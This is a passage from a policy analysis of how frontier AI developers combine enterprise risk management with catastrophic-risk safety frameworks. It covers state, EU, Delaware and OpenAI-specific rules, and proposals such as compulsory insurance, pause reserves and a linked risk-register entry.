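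New York thus dropped a legal limit on risk and kept a duty to disclose. Its definition of catastrophic risk, its exclusion of lost equity value and its ten framework subjects match California's almost word for word. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it only to describe how it "approaches" them, a small difference that may matter in court.

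New York has a stronger regulator on paper. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act, charge large developers for its costs, and be able to add reporting and publication requirements. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and doesn't specify who inside a company should be responsible for the risk.

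Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of large AI developers. The audits start in 2028, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that they must assess a company's internal controls. In an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that assessment includes the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out its safety framework.

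The word "empowerment" is useful because a company can easily designate a safety officer without giving them real authority. To judge whether the officer was empowered, an auditor would want to see the budget and reporting line, and to know what happened the last time the officer objected to a launch. The same bill requires the auditor to be financially independent of the developer and to have experience with technical experts in AI safety. But the auditor checks compliance with the developer's framework and the statute, and so could approve a company that faithfully followed a weak framework.

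Supporters of the state laws defend this restraint. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a fair argument against writing test scores into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring a board committee, since board committees change slowly.

### The EU Code of Practice

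The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risk". This means risks specific to the models' most advanced capabilities that significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, much as Guide 51 does, so it does not measure risk by a provider's own losses.

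The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the Code is voluntary but the legal duties behind it are binding. Meta declined to sign, so it has to satisfy the European Commission by other means. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must adopt a framework meant to ensure that the systemic risks from its models "are acceptable". The signatory sets its own acceptance criteria, including risk tiers, and must justify them and describe the safeguards each tier requires. If it finds a model's risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess the model before going ahead.

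On this point the Code is stricter than the American state laws, under which a developer could in principle publish a framework that let its chief executive accept any risk. A signatory to the Code can't release a model after judging its systemic risk unacceptable. It can still choose lenient criteria, and the Commission would then have to argue that the company's justification was inadequate.

A signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. Safety staff can hardly make that estimate without knowing the company's research and product plans, so the Code requires some of the information sharing that supporters of integration want.

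#### Four responsibilities

The Code is much more precise than the state laws about who does what. It divides responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that providers must allocate responsibility at five levels, beginning with the management body in its supervisory and executive functions. The others are operational teams and, where a company has them, internal and external assurance providers. The Code presumes that a company has complied if it follows this pattern, as appropriate to its risks:

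| Responsibility | Who holds it in the Code's model arrangement |
|---|---|
| Oversight of the whole process | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run the relevant core business, such as the head of research or the head of product |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run that business, such as a chief risk officer |
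| Assurance that the process works | A person such as the head of internal audit, with outside assessors where appropriate |

This is the three lines model that banks use, with a board committee on top. The Code also makes management responsible for giving these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The safety team that got three days for its biological tests would have a valid complaint under that provision.

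The pattern doesn't amount to a duty to use ERM. An independent council, rather than the audit committee, could oversee the risks, and smaller companies face simpler requirements. But the pattern would not fit a company whose safety team was solely responsible for every catastrophic risk, with no role for the executives who build the models.

A company can also adopt the language of a risk framework more easily than it can change its structure. METR (2025) released a public-domain template framework that is written to match the Code and includes a section on responsibility for risk. The template saves work and helps outsiders compare companies, but a developer could fill in its executives' names in an hour without changing what any of them does.

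#### Enforcement in Europe

The Act's timetable gave the Commission the power to fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A fine that size is large enough to appear near the top of an ordinary risk register, so even managers who cared only about the firm's losses would have a reason to comply.

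Providers may not expect to pay fines. When the Commission published the Code, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have systemic risk duties. A unit of 100 could read those providers' reports closely, but it would need access and technical skill to find out whether a chief risk officer had any influence over a launch.

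### Proposals in Congress

No federal statute yet settles these questions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Federal proposals include Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people. That liability would bring some harm to the public into the corporate risk register, because the developer could have to pay for it.

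If one of these bills passed, the government, rather than the company, would make the most important decision about some releases. The developer would still have to decide how its own staff prepared for that decision.

### Balancing interests in a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct", and the public benefit named in the company's charter.

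The duty matters most when a safeguard is good for society but bad for the owners, like the $1 billion safeguard in the earlier example. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation have wide discretion and could defend the purchase as protecting the company's reputation or future, but they would have trouble defending it if they admitted that it would never pay for itself. Directors of a public benefit corporation could admit this and still buy the safeguard.

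The directors could also refuse. The statute requires them to balance three interests but assigns no relative weights and sets no fixed safety threshold. They satisfy the duty if their decision is "both informed and disinterested" and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Reasonable people could disagree about a model that earned $5 billion a year and caused expected public harm of $1.7 billion, so a court would probably accept either decision.

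However, the requirement to be "informed" does constrain boards somewhat. A board that saw only a register of lawsuits, lost customers and falling revenue would struggle to show that it had balanced the public's interests, because it would have no information about potential harm to the public. The statute doesn't require that information to come from a separate safety framework, so a column for public harm in the ordinary risk report might be enough.

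Only stockholders can sue to enforce directors' duty to balance profit against other interests. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to people injured by a model. To sue a listed company's directors, a stockholder needs 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's share-sale value of $1.5 trillion, $2 million is about 0.00013% of the company. Many investors could therefore sue, but few would have a financial reason to complain that directors had favored profit.

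A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, this now takes a majority vote of the stockholders unless the charter requires more. xAI was a public benefit corporation in Nevada until it dropped the status in 2024.

### Directors' duty to oversee central risks

Directors of every kind of Delaware corporation also have a duty of oversight, called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 decision. They breach it if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting and control, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it produces.

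Under *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court, directors have to make a "good faith effort" to create a reasonable system for the board to monitor risks central to the business. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the stockholder's complaint, the board had no food safety committee and didn't regularly discuss food safety, and reports of contamination reached managers but not directors. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The court let the case proceed because managers' compliance with regulations didn't show that the board was overseeing safety.

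The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors in 2021. For a company whose main product is an advanced AI model, a severe danger from that model is at least as central to the business as contaminated ice cream was to Blue Bell's. A board that received no regular reports on that danger would be taking a legal risk as well as a moral one.

A full board that discussed model safety every quarter could satisfy the duty, and so could an audit committee that took the subject seriously. Directors don't have to choose a particular scoring method, create a separate committee or succeed in preventing harm. They are liable only if they acted in bad faith, which is very hard to prove. Even then, the claim is for the company's own losses, as in the Boeing case.

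Delaware courts have also been reluctant to apply the duty to ordinary business risks. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over subprime mortgage losses, because the duty doesn't make directors personally liable for failing to "properly evaluate business risk". The successful pleadings against Blue Bell and Boeing involved products that the law already required to be safe. An AI developer's directors might once have argued that releasing a powerful model was a business judgement in a field with few rules.

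SB 53 weakens that argument because it requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. A report that staff had skipped a promised test would now be a warning of possible lawbreaking. Directors who read the report and did nothing would be in a much worse legal position than directors who had made a business decision that turned out badly. No court has yet decided such a case against an AI company. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's decisions don't bind its directors.

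### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI is subject to stricter terms than any of these general laws impose. A non-profit controlled the company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced the terms on October 28.

On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI's commercial company must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware's statute would otherwise require them to balance such interests with the mission. In deciding whether a model was safe enough to release, for example, the directors could not legally consider that it might earn $5 billion.

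The conditions also state that the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

Other terms deal with siloing. The committee's chair can't sit on the commercial company's board but may observe all meetings of that board and its committees. The chair also receives the information the company regularly gives its directors, plus anything else it gives them about safety and security. This is meant to let one person know the business without being responsible for its profits. Within a year, the Foundation also had to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who weren't on the commercial board.

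Two uncertainties remain. First, somebody has to decide which questions count as safety and security issues. Releasing a model with a dangerous ability clearly is one. The year's allocation of computing power looks like an ordinary budget decision, but it may determine whether the safety team gets three days or two weeks for its work. Second, the mission can support a risky release. If directors believed that a less careful rival was about to take the lead, they could argue that launching first would benefit humanity, without mentioning money.

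### Which arrangements the law allows

The table below shows how the rules apply to a large developer. New York's rules take effect in January. The EU column assumes the developer signed the Code, and the last column applies only to OpenAI.

| Arrangement | California and New York | EU Code | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM that counts only firm loss, with no published framework | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
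| ERM that counts public harm, with a published framework | Allowed | Allowed if the company sets and applies acceptance criteria | Ruled out unless the Foundation's committee can halt releases |
| Standalone safety process | Allowed | A poor fit if the executives who build the models own none of the risk | Allowed, but the commercial directors keep their own duty on safety |
| Linked | Allowed | Closest to the Code's model arrangement | Allowed |

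On paper, the law thus rules out the worst form of dilution, since a large developer can't define catastrophic risk by its share price or keep its whole approach in a confidential register. It can still keep a register of losses to the firm alongside its safety framework, and only the Code and OpenAI's agreements do much to control which of the two takes priority in a launch decision.

The law does less to address siloing. California and New York require a separate document, but a developer can comply whether its safety staff work within enterprise risk management or have no contact with the enterprise risk officer. The EU Code regulates the process, including how developers divide responsibility and supply resources, and takes most of that process from ordinary corporate risk management. Of the rules discussed here, only OpenAI's agreements require a separate body with the power to stop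 a release, and they bind no other company.

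## Proposals for combining the two

The law leaves developers to decide most of how the two are combined, and several people have made proposals. Some proposals give safety staff a formal place in company governance, which addresses siloing. Others make the company pay for more of the harm it could do to the public, which addresses dilution. A third group protects decisions to withhold a model against pressure from people who would profit from its release. A company could adopt all three kinds, since each addresses a different problem.

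### Giving safety a place in company governance

An AI safety team could take part in ERM the way the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes for cybersecurity teams. It would keep its threat models and test results in its own detailed register and send a short entry on each hazard to the company's register. Directors would then see the pathogen risk alongside the risk of a cloud failure, and the chief financial officer would see what the safeguards cost.

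The main danger is that an entry in the corporate risk register may leave out harm to the public. A safety team that copied NIST's model register without adding a column for that harm would get the board's attention but would also dilute the focus on catastrophic risk.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the template written to match the EU Code, has a company ask whether staff have the "skills, training, resources, and domain knowledge" for their duties, a question also found in NIST's playbook for managing AI risk. METR bases much of the template's division of labour on Jonas Schuett's paper *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*.

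Schuett applies the three lines model to AI developers, much as the EU Code does. In the first line, responsibility passes down from executives to the managers of particular activities. For example, the head of research might be responsible for all the risks from the company's models, while the manager of the biology programme tracks the pathogen risk. In the third line, internal auditors can interview researchers, attend meetings, run their own audits or commission outside ones.

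Auditors can check whether a company followed its safety framework. They can also assess whether the framework is good enough, but they would need specialists to do so.

PG&E's history is the best argument against relying on this structure. A senior executive owned each of the company's top ten risks, but the pipeline work still didn't get done. A risk owner without a budget can only report that the work is late. The head of research at an AI company may also be responsible for the launch date, so making that person the risk owner would create a conflict of interest. A chief risk officer and an auditor can expose the conflict, but under this model neither can stop a launch.

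### Making the company pay for public harm

Insurance could change how much a company stands to lose, whereas reorganising the company doesn't. A premium is an ordinary business cost, so it would appear even in a risk register that counted only the company's own losses. If the premium rose with the danger to the public, managers who cared only about the company's money would have a reason to reduce that danger.

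*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers, argues for requiring developers to carry liability insurance. A safety inspector paid by the developer has little to lose from being lenient, whereas an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own capital. Car insurers fund an institute that rates vehicles for safety, and they need accurate ratings because they pay the claims.

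#### A mutual insurer

Ordinary insurers are reluctant to cover AI catastrophes, so developers might have to insure one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research.

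In an article that January, Trout explained why a mutual might do more for safety than an outside insurer. A homeowner who fireproofs a wall also protects the neighbours, but they don't pay for it. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits whenever the wall stops a fire from spreading. A developer that does safety research has the same problem as the homeowner, because rivals can copy the results. A mutual that covered all the leading developers would keep much more of the benefit. It would charge each member according to its risk and level of activity, and no single member would control the board.

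Some evidence suggests that insurers can price rare disasters when their own money is at stake. Trout reports that by the 1970s, insurers of American nuclear plants estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years. However, reactors changed slowly, while an AI insurer would have to price the risk of a model that its developer might replace within months.

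In a longer 2025 study, Trout doubts that a suitable insurer would form by itself. Trout wants governments to require the few frontier developers to buy cover for named catastrophes only, with a limit of at least $2 billion. The policies couldn't have the usual exclusions for weapons of mass destruction or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers also couldn't buy the cover from a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because such a subsidiary isn't independent and has no reason to care about the rest of the industry.

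Trout spoke with insurers, and a few seemed likely to offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. The developers could then form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them. If they didn't, the government could make insurance companies cover them jointly at a higher price.

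Trout also identifies what may be the mutual's worst weakness. In a negligence case, courts usually compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the entire industry can therefore reduce its payouts by keeping normal practice undemanding. It would help careless members catch up with the rest but might oppose a member who wanted to raise the standard for everyone. Trout proposes strict liability, under which normal practice wouldn't affect what a company owed. Without that change in the law, a mutual could do more to protect developers from lawsuits than to protect the public from harm.

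Skeptics have seen something similar in cyber insurance. Trout acknowledges that after some break-ins, insurers provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This reduced the legal risk but made another break-in more likely.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist also have a commercial interest in their proposal. The biographies in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* list Dattani and Kvist as co-founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops standards, audits and risk models for AI insurers. Trout has worked for the company too, and Dattani also sits on METR's board. Their analysis may still be right, and Trout states the objections more clearly than many critics do, but the company would probably gain if governments made this insurance compulsory.

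#### Harm larger than anyone can pay

Cover of $2 billion would pay for 0.02% of the $10 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example. At 10% of the limit, the premium would be $200 million a year. A company that bought the $1 billion safeguard would lose money even if the mutual waived its whole premium. A mutual of this size could change behaviour only by making the safeguard a condition of membership, and its members would have to vote for a rule that cost them more than it saved.

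Members would have more reason to do so if they were liable for one another's disasters, as American nuclear operators are. Reddy explains in a newsletter that after a major accident every licensed operator owes an extra premium, whoever caused the accident, and that the industry set up its own safety body partly for that reason. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), called shared residual liability, would make the leading AI developers share liability for any harm left over once insurance ran out.

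Suppose five developers, each worth $500 billion, share liability without limit. Together they could lose $2.5 trillion, so halving one member's 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe is worth $1.25 billion a year to the group. The group should therefore insist on the $1 billion safeguard that the company alone would refuse. However, the group would still count only a quarter of the harm, and a careful developer would hesitate to join because a catastrophe caused by the most reckless member could bankrupt it.

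Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, argue that such bonds could cover the gap left by ordinary insurance and push developers towards tougher safety standards. But the sums are likely to stay small beside the worst harms, since a $10 billion policy would cover only a thousandth of the losses from a $10 trillion catastrophe. According to GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurance limits in the billions for AI agents in general are achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates.

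An advance fee can get around the cap, because a company that could never pay $10 trillion may be able to pay for a 0.1% chance of it. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government programme that would charge developers according to the risk they create and cover any resulting disasters. For the company in the example, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $10 billion a year. The $1 billion safeguard would halve that fee, so even a company with no concern for the public would buy it.

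The size of such a fee depends heavily on the estimated probability. Over the earlier range of 0.001% to 1%, the fee would run from $100 million to $100 billion a year. At the bottom of the range, the safeguard would save only $50 million, so the company would reject it. Developers would have a strong incentive to argue for the lowest estimate. Trout points out that governments, like companies, couldn't pay for an existential disaster. The fee could still discourage one, but it would be a tax, since nobody would be left to compensate.

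#### Pricing hypothetical disasters

A government could also ask insurers to estimate the cost of AI disasters without requiring them to cover any. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, base this idea on the terrorism insurance programme that the US Congress created after the September 11 attacks.

Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack in detail. Insurers estimate the losses and how they would be split with the government, which shares the cost of very large attacks. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion. All but small insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond. The programme costs only $4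 million to $7 million a year.

An AI scenario might describe an epidemic started with instructions from a model, or an attack by an AI system on several cloud providers at once. The results would be useful in a corporate risk register. If every developer had to use the same official estimate of a scenario's severity, none could understate its risk by choosing a lower one. The scenario's details might also suggest safeguards that nobody had considered.

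Carpenter and colleagues take seriously the objection that AI disasters may be too large and unpredictable for this exercise. One failure could set off others across the world, while the terrorism scenarios are mostly local. They reply that an epidemic or a cyberattack does similar damage whether or not AI helped to cause it, and that in 2001 people considered terrorism uninsurable too. Both replies are reasonable for pathogens and cyberattacks but weaker for loss of control over AI, which resembles nothing that insurers already cover.

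They also expect the discipline of underwriting to exclude the least plausible catastrophes. That seems doubtful, because an insurer can calculate the cost of an attack on Atlanta without deciding how likely one is. The exercise therefore estimates how severe a loss would be, but the company still has to find its probability elsewhere. Insurers also know most about the losses their policies cover, so a version for AI would need separate questions about deaths and uninsured damage.

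The exercise can estimate the damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe because nobody has to pay that amount. For the same reason, the estimate wouldn't change what the company stands to lose. It would affect a launch only if a fee, a premium or a safety threshold depended on it.

### Protecting the decision to pause

Even a company with good estimates and someone clearly responsible for each risk may release a model because it can't afford to wait. Two days after Anthropic filed its prospectus, Sharma proposed a three-part test for boards: whether someone has the authority to pause a release, whether the company has enough money to sustain the delay, and whether people who bypass the rules face consequences.

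Sharma wants the company to specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what has to change before work resumes, and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause, including the chief executive, would have to be named and to record their reasons before the model is released.

The most original part of the proposal is setting money aside for launch delays. The company in the earlier example expects its model to earn $5 billion a year, so a 90-day delay costs about $1.2 billion in profit. If it also owes $600 million for reserved computing power it can't use, it needs to be able to absorb a shortfall of $1.8 billion. If the board discovers this the week before launch, it will be tempted to decide that the tests are good enough. It can judge the safety evidence more calmly if it has already set the money aside and told investors that the launch may slip.

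Sharma calls 90 days a stress test rather than a standard. Some safeguards take much longer to build. If better monitoring took a year, the same company would need more than $7 billion, and a 90-day reserve would only postpone the argument over whether to keep pausing. A company that is losing money may be unable to set aside either sum, but its board would at least know that the company was unlikely to keep its promise to pause.

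Sharma wants companies to respond to a bypassed safeguard by promptly escalating the matter to a board committee, planning how to correct the problem, and imposing clear consequences on the people responsible. Customers could help by negotiating for notice when a developer weakens a protection, and for the right to end the contract. Penalties would add to the pressure to understate a model's abilities, so the company would need to penalise weak testing and concealment at least as heavily as openly overriding a safeguard.

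METR's example framework gives more detail on how to keep the people who judge safety independent. An oversight committee meets at least quarterly and can take concerns to the full board without going through the chief executive. The head of internal audit reports directly to the board, and the company regularly runs anonymous surveys asking employees whether they feel able to raise concerns.

The framework is unusually specific about what gets reported and to whom. At least once a quarter, outside experts answer questions such as whether the company's internal models are far more capable than the public knows, and whether a few employees could take control of a powerful system with little oversight. Employees can comment anonymously on the experts' report, which then goes to the board and to governments. This would make it much harder for executives to hide a problem from the board, but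 directors could still choose to ignore it.

METR doesn't present any of this as its ideal, and it cautions that the document is neither state of the art nor enough to reduce risks to an acceptable level.

### A linked register entry

A single entry in the risk register can combine these proposals. The table below shows a hypothetical entry for the earlier example of a $500 billion developer whose model could help a novice make a pathogen.

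| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A novice uses the model to make and release a known pathogen |
| Public severity | Highest grade: mass deaths and about $10 trillion in harm |
| Threshold status | **Breached.** The limit is a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Required safeguards | Stop 80% of dangerous attempts; they now stop 67%. Budget of $50 million, due in 90 days |
| Residual risk | 1 in 6,000 a year, or $1.7 billion a year in expected public harm |
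| Firm loss | At most $83 million a year in expected loss |
| Owner | Head of research; the chief risk officer monitors the work |
| Escalation | Board risk committee told within two days; no release while the breach lasts |
| Override record | None. Any override needs a name and written reasons before release |

One rule governs the entry: firm loss may raise a risk's priority but never relax a safety threshold.

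This entry takes its limit, severity and required safeguards from the safety framework, as in the paired indicators that Campos and colleagues propose. It takes its owner, budget and route to the board from ERM. It lists deaths and financial losses in separate rows so that nobody can offset one against the other, whereas California's utilities combine them into one figure.

Under the rule, the breach blocks the model's release regardless of the $83 million. In a list ranked by loss to the company, the entry would fall far below the supply failure, which has an expected cost of $1 billion.

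Firm loss can still speed up the repair. The company forgoes $5 billion a year while it waits, so it has a strong reason to spend $50 million on better safeguards and assign its best engineers to them. If the company finds two breaches that are equally dangerous to the public, but one would also let a competitor steal its model, it can reasonably fix that one first.

The override field allows exceptions to the rule when waiting would itself endanger the public, such as during an epidemic that the model could help to stop. Lost revenue would not be a valid reason. A company could also give a board committee the power to halt a release even when the entry shows no breach, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can.

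#### How the entry could still fail

The easiest way to get around the entry's limit is to change an estimate. If an analyst lowered the estimated yearly chance of a serious attempted attack from 5% to 2%, the status would change to "within limit", even though the model and its safeguards were the same. The analyst might have good evidence for the change, or might be trying to avoid delaying a launch that is a week away. The second case would be easier to spot if the chief risk officer had to approve such changes and the old figure stayed visible beside the new one.

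Executives could also change the limit to 1 in 5,000, and the model would pass. In METR's example framework, both the oversight committee and the assurance function must approve any revision. This is a stronger check than leaving revisions to management, but an internal auditor who has approved a rule is less likely to criticise it later.

An override can have a commercial motive disguised as a public one, for instance by the argument that rivals are less careful. The written record lets directors challenge that argument, but it doesn't help if they share the chief executive's interest in the launch.

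The company's priorities can weaken a threshold even if nobody changes it. If the company assigns most of its safety engineers to risks that threaten its own revenue, the pathogen safeguards will be late. The delay does little harm while the model is unreleased and nobody is using it, but if customers already have the model, every week of delay exposes the public to a risk above the limit. The entry therefore needs a date after which the company must restrict or withdraw the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

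Victims' lawyers could also use a frank entry against the company after an epidemic, because it would show that the company had recorded a breach and estimated the expected harm. The company's own lawyers may advise staff to write "under review" instead, much as the cyber insurers' lawyers kept investigators' findings hidden. Directors would then learn very little about the danger from the register.
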